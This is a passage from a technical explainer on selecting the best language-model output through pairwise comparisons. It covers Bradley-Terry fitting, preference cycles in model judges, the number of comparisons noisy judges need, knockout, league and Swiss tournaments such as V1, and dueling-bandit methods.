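Pukdee and colleagues also give a condition for an exact fit. There must be a positive number $h$ for each candidate such that, for every pair that meets,

$$\frac{P(y \text{ beats } y')}{P(y' \text{ beats } y)} = \frac{h(y)}{h(y')}.$$

The score is then $\log h$. The condition means odds must multiply along a chain. In the example, the odds are 11 to 9 that A beats B and 9 to 1 that B beats C, so A should beat C at odds of 11 to 1, or 92% of the time, but the true figure is 55%. With six pairs and only three independent score differences, no set of scores can match every probability.

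Bradley-Terry scores fit the preferences exactly if, for each prompt, the winning answer is drawn from one distribution and the losing answer is drawn independently from another. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how much more likely it is under the first distribution than under the second. Conversely, any preferences that Bradley-Terry scores fit exactly could have come from data collected this way. Independence probably doesn't hold when someone makes the winning answer by editing the losing one.

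### When scores do not exist

Sometimes no best scores exist. If a candidate never loses, raising its score always makes the verdicts more probable, so no finite score is best. Fang and colleagues cite a 1957 result by Lester Ford that gives the exact condition for finite best scores to exist and be unique, apart from the arbitrary zero point. However you divide the candidates into two groups, each group must contain a candidate that has beaten someone in the other.

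The sky example fails this test because no candidate beat B. Scores are also never finite when a judge compares each pair once and the verdicts all fit a single ranking. Infinite scores can produce the wrong winner, because a candidate whose only comparison was a lucky win would outrank one that won nine out of ten.

Regularization solves this by pulling scores toward zero unless the evidence is strong. Ridge regularization adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared scores. A Bayesian prior has a similar effect because it treats extreme scores as unlikely from the start. One such prior is equivalent to giving each candidate an imaginary win and an imaginary loss against an opponent with a score of zero. If all the real opponents also have scores of zero, a candidate with one win from one comparison has two wins and one loss, for a score of log 2, or 0.69. A candidate with nine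 wins from ten has ten wins and two losses, for a score of log 5, or 1.61, so it ranks higher.

If A is compared only with B, and C only with D, the results show the margin within each pair but not which pair is better. Ridge regularization still gives a single set of scores by centering each pair's scores on zero, but this assumes that the pairs are equally good on average. A few comparisons between the pairs would provide evidence of which is better. Even when comparisons link all the candidates, the links can be too weak to give precise scores, which is the problem of connectivity in reward learning.

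### What are preference cycles?

A preference cycle occurs when a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Bradley-Terry scores cannot reproduce a cycle, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. The poem example shows that the scores can also fail to fit a judge's preferences when there is no cycle.

Some cycles in the verdicts arise by chance. Comparing three candidates in pairs has eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a judge who picks at random produces a cycle 25% of the time. Even a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly produces one about 13% of the time when the candidates have scores of 0, 1 and 2 and each pair is compared once. An observed cycle therefore doesn't prove that the underlying preferences are cyclic. Repeating the comparisons would show whether it persists.

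### How often do model judges produce cycles?

Xu and colleagues had two OpenAI models judge answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a test of chat models. Each judge saw every pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the results. Across four sets of three answering models, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, most often when the three models were of similar strength. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 21% to 23%, close to the rate coin tosses would produce. The order of the answers affected at least one of its three preferences on more than 96% of instructions.

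Two other studies report lower rates. Gupta and Kumar's judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When asked which summary was more coherent, they produced cycles in 0.8% to 4.1% of triples. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a rate of 2.0% for one set of GPT-4o labels. These rates come from different tasks and definitions, so small differences between the studies mean little.

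Better judges generally produce fewer cycles. *Who can we trust?* (2026) estimated the reliability of several model judges from their comparisons, and these estimates correlated at 0.90 with how free of cycles the comparisons were. Most of the judges in these studies are now old, so the best current models may do better. However, both Xu and colleagues and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that judges were more inconsistent when they reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, even though this reasoning reduced position bias in the first study and raised accuracy in the second.

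Even when only a small share of triples form cycles, many prompts can have at least one. Eight candidates make 56 triples, and between 33% and 50% of Gupta and Kumar's documents had at least one cycle in the coherence judgments. For one judge, the worst document had cycles in 30% of its triples. Cycles were thus concentrated in a minority of documents, typically those whose summaries differed only slightly in quality.

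Ties create a related contradiction, in which a judge rates A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) counted these contradictions together with cycles, and recorded a tie whenever the verdict changed with the order of the answers. With GPT-4o as judge, 11.7% of sets of four answers and 24.3% of sets of five contained a contradiction, most of them involving ties. Adding up the judge's probabilities for each verdict across both orders, instead of declaring a tie, cut these rates to 2.8% and 6.0%. Many of these contradictions are harmless, since a judge may miss the small differences between A and B and between B and C but notice the larger one between A and C.

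### What each rule does with a cycle

In best-of-N, a cycle matters most if it involves the leading candidates. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled several answers per prompt from a single model. They counted the prompts with a cycle and those with no Condorcet winner, meaning no answer that beats all the others. The counts differ because a cycle among weak answers can still leave a Condorcet winner. Both problems were frequent when there were enough candidates. Having the judge assess each checklist item separately made them less common but did not eliminate them.

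Suppose a cycle does include all the leaders: X beats Y 90% of the time, Y beats Z 60% of the time, and Z beats X 60% of the time. The rules then behave as follows, provided that every pair meets equally often:

- There is no Condorcet winner, and Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie.
- Win rate picks X, with 0.65 against 0.50 for Z and 0.35 for Y, because X has the most lopsided victory.
- Bradley-Terry also picks X. Its scores imply that X beats Z 60% of the time, the reverse of the truth.
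- Elo ratings keep shifting with the latest results, and if the ratings are close, the order of the matches can decide the winner.
- A knockout in which each majority favorite wins its match picks whichever candidate joins last. If X beats Y first, Z then beats X, and the other two orders work the same way.

Another option is to pick an output at random, with probabilities set so that no single rival would beat the pick more than half the time. Zhang and colleagues describe this solution, which game theorists call the von Neumann winner. In the example, it picks Z two-thirds of the time and X and Y one-sixth of the time each. Z gets the largest share because it beats X, which would otherwise dominate. Because the pick can change from one draw to the next, someone who needs one answer may reasonably prefer a rule that always gives the same result.

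Another approach is to remove the contradictions before choosing a winner. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) generates variants of each prompt, filters out inconsistent patterns of comparisons and then applies an ordinary ranking method. Gupta and Kumar instead tested a method that finds the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts. It agreed with human rankings better than win rate did for one judge, worse for another and equally well for the other two. Each difference was one pair out of the 28 that eight systems make, so the method had no clear advantage over counting wins when cycles were this rare.

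## How many comparisons does it take to find the best output?

Finding the best of N outputs takes N−1 comparisons if the judge never errs. A judge that sometimes errs needs more, but the number still grows only in proportion to N if its errors are independent and it is clearly better than chance on every pair.

### A judge that never errs

A candidate is ruled out only by losing a comparison, and each comparison has only one loser. Ruling out all but one of N candidates therefore takes at least N−1 comparisons. A knockout tournament uses exactly N−1, and so does comparing the current winner with each new candidate in turn, as in the sky example.

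Suppose there are 64 candidates but only enough money for 15 comparisons. *Quantum ordinal optimization under a fixed comparison budget* (2026) proves that no way of choosing pairs beats picking 16 candidates at random and running a knockout among them. This finds the best of the 64 with probability 16/64, or 25%, and one of the best four with probability 69%. Using the 15 comparisons on 30 candidates, the most they can cover, doesn't help.

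A model can judge many pairs at once, so more comparisons don't necessarily take more time. In a knockout, all the comparisons in a round can run in parallel, but each round has to wait for the previous one to finish. Each round halves the number of remaining outputs, so a knockout among N outputs takes about log₂ N rounds.

| Schedule for 64 candidates | Comparisons | Successive rounds |
|---|---|---|
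| Current winner meets the next candidate | 63 | 63 |
| Knockout | 63 | 6 |
| Swiss | 192 | 6 |
| Round-robin | 2,016 | 1 |

A knockout among N candidates takes N − 1 comparisons over about log₂ N rounds, and the two numbers are easy to confuse. *Joint Consistency* (2026) overstates the number of comparisons, putting it on the order of N log N. That would be right if all N candidates played in every round, as they do in the Swiss schedule that *ArenaRL* (2026) tested, which has N/2 matches in each of about log₂ N rounds.

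Sorting all the candidates takes more comparisons than finding the best one. There are 64! possible orders of 64 candidates, and no comparison is guaranteed to rule out more than half of those that remain, so even a perfect judge may need log₂(64!) ≈ 296 comparisons to sort them.

### A judge that makes independent errors

Now let each verdict be right with some fixed probability above one half, independently of all the others, and let δ be the acceptable chance of ending up with the wrong winner. An obvious approach is to repeat each of the N−1 comparisons until its majority verdict is wrong with probability at most δ/N. The errors then add up to at most δ. Each comparison needs on the order of log(N/δ) repeats, for a total of the order of N log(N/δ). ("Of the order of" means up to a constant factor, which here depends on the judge's accuracy.)

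Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994) proved in *Computing with Noisy Information* that finding the best of N candidates with error probability at most δ takes on the order of N log(1/δ) comparisons. One of their methods is a knockout tournament that compares each pair once in the first round, three times in the second, five times in the third and so on. Half of all pairings occur in the first round, so using few comparisons there saves the most. The best candidate may lose early, but its chance of losing falls so quickly from round to round that the sum of these chances stays bounded however many rounds there are.

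With 64 candidates, this schedule takes

$$32\cdot 1+16\cdot 3+8\cdot 5+4\cdot 7+2\cdot 9+1\cdot 11 = 177$$

comparisons. In general the total is below 3N. If the judge is right about every pair 70% of the time, the best candidate wins all six of its matches with probability 33%. Holding every match to three votes costs slightly more, at 189 comparisons, and gives only 23%. To bring the chance of failure down to δ, Feige and colleagues multiply the number of games in every round by a constant times log(1/δ).

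Sorting with the same judge takes on the order of N log(N/δ) comparisons. All N−1 pairs of neighbors in the final order have to be right, whereas finding the best candidate depends only on the comparisons that involve it. For a fixed δ, the number of comparisons per candidate therefore grows with N when sorting but not when finding the best. Finding the top k falls in between, at on the order of N log(m/δ) comparisons, where m is the smaller of k and N−k.

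Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions*, worked out the constant. If each verdict is wrong with probability q, the average number of comparisons that is both sufficient and necessary approaches

$$\frac{N\log(1/\delta)}{(1-2q)\log\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

as δ becomes small. For 64 candidates and a δ of 5%, the formula gives about 110 comparisons when the judge is right 90% of the time, 570 at 70% and 2,400 at 60%. A δ of 5% is not very small, so these are rough guides, but they show that the judge's accuracy can matter far more than the number of candidates.

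A thought experiment proves that fewer comparisons are not enough. If a method makes M comparisons among N candidates, at least one losing candidate is compared with better ones no more than about M/N times. If that candidate were actually the best, only the outcomes of those comparisons would have different probabilities, so the method cannot reliably tell the two situations apart unless M/N is large enough. The method that achieves the bound starts by finding the best of a small random sample. It then compares every other candidate with that one and holds a tournament among the few that seem better.

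Both this method and a knockout use earlier results to decide which candidates to compare next. *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the number of comparisons rises to at least the order of N² if all the pairs must be fixed in advance. When the judge is equally accurate on every pair, only direct comparisons between the top two candidates show which of them is better. Nobody knows beforehand which two those are, so the schedule has to cover every pair thoroughly.

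### When a nearly best output is enough

Real judges are less accurate on close pairs. If the top two outputs are almost equal, finding the better one can take more comparisons than all the rest of the search, for almost no gain in quality.

It makes more sense to accept any candidate that is close to the best. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*, state the cost of doing so, which earlier work had established for a single winner. It is of the order of

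$$\frac{N}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

Here N is the number of candidates. The tolerance ε sets how close the chosen candidate must be to the true best, which it must have at least a 50% − ε chance of beating in a comparison. As before, δ is the acceptable chance of failing to find such a candidate. With ε at 0.05, the chosen candidate would win at least 45% of the time against the best, which puts it within 0.2 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. Some sets of candidates require this many comparisons, so no method can improve on this order of growth in general.

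Doubling the number of candidates doubles the number of comparisons needed, and halving ε quadruples it. Reducing the chance of failure twentyfold, from 5% to 0.25%, only doubles the number of comparisons.

The result assumes that verdicts are independent and that the win probabilities meet two conditions. First, a candidate's chance of winning must not fall when it meets a weaker opponent. Second, if A is better than B and B is better than C, A's advantage over C must not exceed the sum of A's advantage over B and B's advantage over C. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models satisfy both conditions, but preference cycles violate the first.

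The number of votes can also vary by pair. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) describes a knockout that repeats each comparison until one candidate's win rate is clearly above 50%, so lopsided matches end quickly. A near-tie can take many repeats, but the total number of comparisons still grows in proportion to N.

### Knockouts between right and wrong answers

Any correct answer to a math problem will do, and finding one is easier than finding the single best candidate. Chen, Pan and colleagues analyze this case in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2024). In their knockout tournament, a model generates N answers, which are paired at random. A judge, which can be the same model, compares each pair K times. The answer that wins more comparisons advances, with ties broken at random.

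The method rests on two assumptions about the problem at hand. The model must have some chance $g > 0$ of writing a correct answer. And whenever a correct answer meets an incorrect one, each verdict must be right with probability at least $a > 0.5$. The condition on $a$ has to hold for every such pair, including the most persuasive wrong answer the model ever writes. Under these assumptions,

$$P(\text{wrong output}) \le (1-g)^N + \lceil \log_2 N\rceil\, e^{-2K(a-0.5)^2}.$$

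The term $(1-g)^N$ is the chance that none of the N answers is correct. The rest of the bound covers the case where at least one is. A correct answer's path through the bracket has at most ⌈log₂ N⌉ matches (log₂ N rounded up), and the exponential is a standard upper bound on the chance that a majority of K votes picks the wrong answer in any one of them. If two correct answers meet, the winner is correct either way, and the path continues with that winner. The chance of a wrong output therefore shrinks exponentially as N and K grow together.

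Chen and colleagues also prove that increasing N alone is enough, even with one vote per match. Let $p$ be the chance that a candidate entering a given round is correct, and let $c$ be the chance that the correct answer wins a match against an incorrect one. A match has two correct candidates with probability $p^2$, and then its winner is certain to be correct. It has exactly one with probability $2p(1-p)$, and then the winner is correct with probability $c$. The chance that a candidate entering the next round is correct is therefore

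$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)c = p + (2c-1)(p-p^2).$$

If $c$ is 0.5, the judge is guessing and $p$ never changes. If $c$ is above 0.5, $p$ rises every round and approaches 1. If $c$ varies from pair to pair but never falls below some value, using that value gives a lower bound for $p$.

### An example with 30% correct answers

Suppose that 30% of a model's answers are correct and that the judge picks the correct answer over an incorrect one 70% of the time, so $2c-1$ is 0.4. With eight candidates and one vote per match, there are three rounds:

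- After round one, $p = 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.21 = 0.384$.
- After round two, $p = 0.384 + 0.4 \times 0.237 = 0.479$.
- After round three, $p = 0.479 + 0.4 \times 0.250 = 0.578$.

The selected output is correct about 58% of the time, although at least one of the eight candidates is correct with probability $1-0.7^8$, or 94%. The judge's errors account for the 36-point gap.

If the errors are independent, five votes per match raise $c$ from 0.70 to 0.84 and the final figure to 77%. The table counts each generated answer and each comparison as one model call.

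| Candidates | Votes per match | Generation calls | Comparison calls | Total calls | Chance that the output is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 15 | 58% |
| 8 | 5 | 8 | 35 | 43 | 77% |
| 64 | 1 | 64 | 63 | 127 | 84% |
| 16 | 7 | 16 | 105 | 121 | 93% |

With about 120 calls, 16 candidates with seven votes per match do much better than 64 candidates with one. Once most of the survivors are correct, an extra round multiplies the chance of a wrong output by about $2(1-c)$. With one vote this is 0.6, so doubling the number of candidates removes only 40% of the remaining failures. Extra votes reduce the multiplier, but the chance of a correct output can never exceed the chance that at least one candidate is correct. Generating an answer may take more compute than comparing two, which would favor extra votes further, but it may take less if the judge has to reason at length.

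The theorem with both N and K gives a much higher estimate of the calls needed than the recursion does. In this example, the theorem guarantees a 95% chance of a correct output with 13 candidates and 64 votes per match, or 781 calls. By the recursion, 16 candidates and nine votes per match are enough, or 151 calls. With a single vote per match, reaching 95% takes 512 candidates and 1,023 calls. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how fast errors shrink than for choosing a budget.

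A program can also enlarge a knockout while running it. If time remains after a tournament of four answers, the program can generate four more, hold a second tournament with them and compare the two winners, which is the same as a tournament of eight.

The gain is largest in tasks with several steps. A model that gets each of ten steps right 30% of the time completes all ten about six times in a million. If the result of every step is instead the winner of a knockout among 16 outputs, with seven votes per match and a judge that is right 70% of the time at each step, the chance of completing all ten rises to 47%. This takes 1,210 calls.

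### Leagues

In a league, each of the N candidates is compared with K opponents drawn at random from the others, and the one with the highest win rate becomes the output. A single loss doesn't eliminate a candidate. The method takes N generation calls and then NK comparison calls, and the calls within each stage can run in parallel.

The assumption is different too. For each possible answer, take the average win rate against answers that the model would write. The model must have some chance $s > 0$ of writing a correct answer whose average win rate exceeds that of every incorrect answer by at least $\Delta > 0$. Other correct answers may be weak. Then

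$$P(\text{wrong output}) \le (1-s)^N + 2N e^{-K\Delta^2/8} + 2N e^{-(N-1)\Delta^2/8}.$$

The three terms account for the chances that no candidate is a strong correct answer, that K comparisons give a misleading win rate, and that the candidates are unrepresentative opponents. This bound is even looser than the one for the knockout. If all the incorrect answers in the 30% example are equally strong, Δ is 0.2, and guaranteeing a 95% chance of success takes about 2,500 candidates with 2,500 comparisons each.

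Chen and colleagues give two small examples in which only one of the two methods has a guarantee. In both examples, the model generates A 20% of the time, B 20% and C 60%, and only A is correct.

| | Knockout succeeds | League succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 40% |
| A beats C | 60% | 90% |
| B beats C | 90% | 50% |
| Average win rate of A | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Average win rate of B | 0.72 | 0.52 |
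| Average win rate of C | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Where the knockout succeeds, A has an advantage in every match, so its chance of winning rises with every round. With one vote per match, it rises slowly, from 20% to 44% with 64 candidates. A league picks B instead, because B does so well against the common answer C, and a bigger league is more certain to make this wrong choice. The poem example has the same conflict between head-to-head results and win rates.

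Where the league succeeds, A's record against C makes up for the judge's usual mistake of preferring B to A. In a knockout with one vote per match, A's chance of winning peaks at about 63% with 64 candidates. It then declines as more candidates are added, because C is gradually eliminated and A faces B more often in the later rounds.

Even when both methods work, a league can waste many comparisons. Suppose the correct answer A and a plausible wrong answer B each make up 5% of the candidates, both beat everything else 90% of the time, and A beats B 70% of the time. Their average win rates differ by only two percentage points, because most of their opponents are poor answers that both beat equally often. Ren and colleagues make a similar point about any method that ranks by win rate. If the better of two candidates wins with probability 2/3, the win rates of the top two out of 64 differ by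 about half a percentage point, and telling them apart by win rate takes on the order of N² comparisons for N candidates.

### Experiments with language models

Chen and colleagues tested the knockout on over 1,000 graduate-level multiple-choice questions from GPQA, 1,400 questions across 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro, and 500 math problems from MATH-500. They used Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion, and a mixture in which each model wrote half the answers and cast half the votes. In these tests, each pair of answers received four votes. The researchers also ran GPT-4o and the reasoning model QwQ-32B on GPQA's "diamond" subset, with two votes per pair.

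On GPQA, the mixture's accuracy rose from 45% with one candidate to 55% with 64. On the diamond subset, QwQ-32B's accuracy rose from 60% to 72% with 16 candidates. The paper reports that the method also works on MMLU-Pro and MATH-500, but the gains varied by subject. In engineering, accuracy scaled well for both models and the mixture, perhaps because a judge can check two lines of reasoning against each other. In philosophy, Llama 3.1 improved more than the other two. Comparison may help less there, since reading two answers side by side does not give the judge a fact it lacks.

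Majority voting, an alternative to the knockout, returns the most common final answer and needs no comparisons. It fails when a wrong answer is more common than the correct one, and it doesn't apply to open-ended writing, where no two answers are the same. With equal numbers of candidates, the knockout was consistently more accurate for every option except Llama 3.1 alone. In some cases it was also more accurate with fewer calls. The mixture did better with a knockout of eight, which takes 36 calls, than with a majority vote of 64, and QwQ-32B did better with a knockout of four, which takes 10 calls, than with a majority vote of 16. The researchers ran each full-sized experiment only once and give no error bars, so small differences are weak evidence.

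The league raised the mixture's accuracy on GPQA from 45% to 53% with 16 candidates. Given the same candidates, it was slightly more accurate than the knockout in some cases and slightly less in others. But a full round-robin of 16 with four votes per pair takes 480 comparison calls, while the knockout takes 60. Comparing each candidate with only four or five others gave about the same accuracy as comparing it with all 15.

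According to the theorems, accuracy approaches 100% with enough candidates wherever their assumptions hold. The 55% accuracy after 64 candidates therefore suggests that the assumptions often fail on GPQA, or that 64 candidates were too few. To check, the researchers estimated $g$ for each question from its 64 answers and $a$ from the verdicts on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, giving more weight to later rounds. The knockout solved most of the questions on which the estimated $a$ was above 0.5. More questions met both conditions with the mixture than with either model alone, which is consistent with the mixture's higher accuracy.

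The researchers then ran the mixture again on the questions that seemed to meet both conditions, leaving out those it always answered correctly. Accuracy rose from 55% to 80% and then leveled off. Raising the cut-off for $a$ to 0.6 or 0.7 brought accuracy closer to 100%. The estimate of $a$ is an average over many pairs, but the theorem requires every pair to be above 0.5, so a question can pass the test and still have one wrong answer that the judge prefers to the correct ones.

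Extra votes helped much less than in the 30% example. Accuracy hardly changed beyond two votes per match for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, or beyond four for the mixture. The judges ran at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model's output nearly the same each time, so the first two votes covered both orders of presentation and later votes mostly repeated them. The calculation behind the jump from 58% to 77% does not hold for these judges because it assumes that each vote's errors are independent.

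Votes may be closer to independent when judges assess different things. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, several model judges decide each match of an eight-candidate knockout, each considering a single aspect, such as logical soundness or domain knowledge. In tests with newer generators, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, this method selected better answers than a general-purpose judge with the same budget.

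## Should the next pair depend on the results so far?

A round-robin of 16 candidates takes 120 comparisons. Only 15 of them involve the best candidate, and only one is between the best and the runner-up. Choosing each pair based on earlier results can move comparisons away from candidates that keep losing and toward those that might still win. But early results are noisy, so a good candidate that loses its first match may get too few chances to recover. A knockout is the extreme case because it eliminates a candidate after one loss.

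### Swiss scheduling

A Swiss tournament, a format borrowed from chess, is a compromise that pairs candidates with similar records but eliminates nobody, so one bad result doesn't rule a candidate out. This pairing brings the leaders together and produces close matches, which give the most information about margins.

*SABER-Math* (2026), a benchmark for mathematical search, used this format with a model judge and 150 candidate documents. The first round paired documents at random. Before each later round, the program sorted the documents by wins, shuffled ties, and worked up from the bottom, pairing each document with the closest-scoring one it had not yet been compared with. The ban on repeat pairings could leave some documents without an opponent in later rounds. Working from the bottom up also pairs the leaders last, when fewer opponents remain, so starting at the top is better when only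 the winner matters.

Swiss schedules can come close to a round-robin when the contestants are whole models. *HumorRank* (2026) ranked nine models by how funny their outputs were and measured how well the rankings from two model judges agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Agreement averaged 0.889 with all 36 pairs per prompt, 0.861 with 12 pairs and 0.806 with eight. First place and the last two places never changed. *PsychePass* (2026) found that four Swiss rounds closely matched a round-robin at about half the cost. But HumorRank combines results from many prompts, so an unlucky match matters less than it would when choosing among outputs for one prompt.

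Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated 100 items with known scores. With about 550 of the 4,950 possible comparisons, Swiss tournaments recovered the scores better than a Bradley-Terry fit to random pairs. Starting with random rounds and switching to Swiss halfway did worse than the Bradley-Terry fit. The methods differed in how they calculated scores as well as how they chose pairs, and the test measured correlation across all items, so the result is only indirect evidence about finding the best one.

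### The V1 algorithm

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, adapted Swiss scheduling to best-of-N, with the same model writing the candidates and judging them. In each comparison, the judge rates both candidates from 1 to 10. The higher rating wins, and equal ratings are a tie. A result between candidates $i$ and $j$ with ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$ gets the weight

$$w_{ij} = \max\left(\frac{|r_i-r_j|}{9},\ 0.1\right).$$

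A candidate's score is its weighted win rate,

$$\mu_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}v_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}},$$

where $v_{ij}$ is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. The ratings are whole numbers, so the minimum weight of 0.1 applies only to ties.

The schedule has two phases:

1. Every candidate meets at least two different opponents. The first pairs are random. After that, each candidate that is still short of two meets the closest-scoring opponent it has not yet faced.
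2. The remaining budget goes to Swiss rounds. The program sorts the candidates by score and works down from the top, pairing each one with the closest-scoring available candidate among the next eight. It prefers new opponents only when two are equally close, so rematches can happen.

When the budget runs out, the candidate with the highest score wins.

Suppose there are six candidates and a budget of 12 comparisons, and that A is the best candidate. With invented ratings, the tournament might go like this:

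| Round | Phase | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimum matches | A 6–7 B, C 9–3 D, E 4–2 F |
| 2 | Minimum matches | A 9–2 F, B 5–8 C, D 3–5 E |
| 3 | Swiss | C 8–4 E, A 8–5 B, D 4–3 F |
| 4 | Swiss | C 6–9 A, E 4–6 B, D 3–3 F |

The scores after each round are:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
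| D | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The judge wrongly prefers B to A in the first round, but only by one point. A then beats F by seven points, which gives it a score of 7/(7+1), or 0.88. B also has one win and one loss, but it won by one point and lost by three, so its score is only 0.25. C and E lead at this stage, and one of them would have been the output if the budget had been six comparisons.

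In round 3, C beats E, and A meets B again because B has the closest score of those left. In round 4, A beats C by three points and finishes at 13/14, or 0.93, while C finishes at 13/16, or 0.81. Counting only wins would tie them at three out of four each.

Three of the six Swiss comparisons in the example, the two between D and F and the one between E and B, were largely wasted because they had almost no bearing on the winner. The weighting is also questionable, because the schedule is designed to produce close matches but close verdicts count least. A's score rose more from beating F, one of the weakest candidates, than from beating C. A Bradley-Terry fit would account for the opponents' strength.

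### Results on code and mathematics

Singh and colleagues tested four open models: the 20-billion- and 120-billion-parameter versions of GPT-OSS, and two 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. Each model wrote 8 or 16 candidates per problem and then made one, two or three comparisons per candidate. For the baseline, the same model rated each candidate separately on the same ten-point scale. The table shows how many percentage points V1 gained over that baseline with 16 candidates.

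| Test | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (165 programming problems) | +7.3 | +6.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (279 programming problems) | +8.6 | +4.3 |
| HMMT 2025 (30 competition math problems) | +10.0 | +6.7 |

The two HMMT gains amount to only three and two problems. For most models and tests, accuracy rose or held steady with more comparisons. On a newer version of LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS-20B solved 40.2% of the hard problems with a single answer and 63.9% with 16 candidates and three comparisons per candidate. It already solved 99.3% of the easy problems, so it had almost no room to improve on them.

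V1 makes more calls than separate ratings when both start from 16 candidates, so the researchers also compared them with the same number of calls. At 64 calls per problem, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on the programming tests with V1 and 33% with separate ratings. The researchers also ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 300 real software bugs, with eight candidate fixes for each. V1 chose a working fix for 33.3% of the bugs, separate ratings for 28.3%, and always taking the first candidate for 26.3%.

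These gains reflect both V1's pairwise comparisons and its adaptive choice of pairs. With 16 candidates and one comparison per candidate, the first phase uses the entire budget, so no Swiss round takes place. At three comparisons per candidate, replacing the schedule with random pairing lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on the newer LiveCodeBench from 76.3% to 72.5%.

That test has 131 problems, so the difference is 100 solved against 95. Even if those five extra problems were the only ones on which the schedule and random pairing differed, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided one time in 16. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model on one test and is weak evidence that the schedule helps.

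### Dueling bandits

The problem of learning the best option from noisy pairwise results is called dueling bandits. A "bandit" is a slot machine, and in the original problem a gambler must find the best of several machines by playing them. In the dueling version, a learner chooses two options at each step and observes only which one wins.

Much of this research tries to minimize regret, the loss that builds up while learning. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, give a common definition. If the best option beats $i$ with probability $0.5+\Delta_i$ and beats $j$ with probability $0.5+\Delta_j$, comparing $i$ with $j$ costs

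$$\frac{\Delta_i+\Delta_j}{2}.$$

If the best option beats $i$ 70% of the time and $j$ 60% of the time, the regret is 0.15. It is zero only when the learner compares the best option with itself. This measure suits a search engine that tests two ranking methods on live users, because poor results annoy them.

In best-of-N, the user sees only the final output, so only the quality of the final choice matters. A comparison takes one call whether the two candidates are terrible or excellent, and comparing a candidate with itself wastes a call. The problem is therefore best-arm identification, also called pure exploration.

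*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) illustrates the difference with medicine and cosmetics. In a trial for a severe disease, the patients need good treatment, so losses during the trial matter. A company testing face creams cares mainly about the cream it eventually sells.

They prove that the two goals conflict, for ordinary bandits that return a numerical reward. Suppose a method keeps its total regret over $n$ steps below a constant times $\varepsilon(n)$, whatever the rewards. Then for any set of at least three different options, some ordering of them gives an expected loss from the final choice of at least

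$$\frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-D\varepsilon(n)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best option and the next, and $D$ is a constant. The best regret-minimizing methods have $\varepsilon(n)=\ln n$, because they rarely try options that look poor. The bound then shrinks only as a power of $n$, so doubling the number of steps can do no more than divide it by a fixed factor. If the learner tries every option equally often, the loss falls exponentially, and doubling the steps can turn an error of 1% into roughly 0.01%.

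This advantage appears only when there are many steps. Bubeck and colleagues found that regret-minimizing methods can make the better final choice when the number of steps is small or moderate. Best-of-N usually allows only a few comparisons per candidate, so the theorem is no reason to rule out those methods.

Comparing options in pairs also reduces the conflict. Under a more lenient measure called weak regret, a comparison adds no regret if either option is the best one, so a learner can keep the current favorite in one slot and test challengers in the other. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* uses its knockout for both goals, and for a fixed minimum gap between candidates, its weak regret also grows only in proportion to the number of candidates.

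### Thompson sampling for pairs

Thompson sampling chooses each option with a probability equal to the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. The program draws one plausible set of strengths at random and acts as if it were true. A candidate with a poor but short record is sometimes assigned a high strength and gets another match, while one with a long losing record almost never is.

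Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, extended this to pairs. For each pair, their method keeps a probability distribution over the chance that one candidate beats the other. If the record is three wins to one, a random draw favors the current loser 19% of the time. If it is 30 wins to 10, this happens less than once in a thousand draws. To choose the next pair, the program:

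1. sets aside candidates that are unlikely to beat the most rivals;
2. draws a win probability for every pair, and picks the remaining candidate that beats the most rivals in that draw;
3. draws again for every candidate against that first pick, and chooses the one with the highest chance of beating it, leaving out any that almost certainly do.

The first step prevents a trap. Suppose candidate 1 beats every rival 50.1% of the time, while candidate 2 loses narrowly to candidate 1 but always beats the others. Random draws will usually credit candidate 2 with more victories, so without the first step the program could go on choosing it for a long time. (By win rate, though, candidate 2 would be the right choice.)

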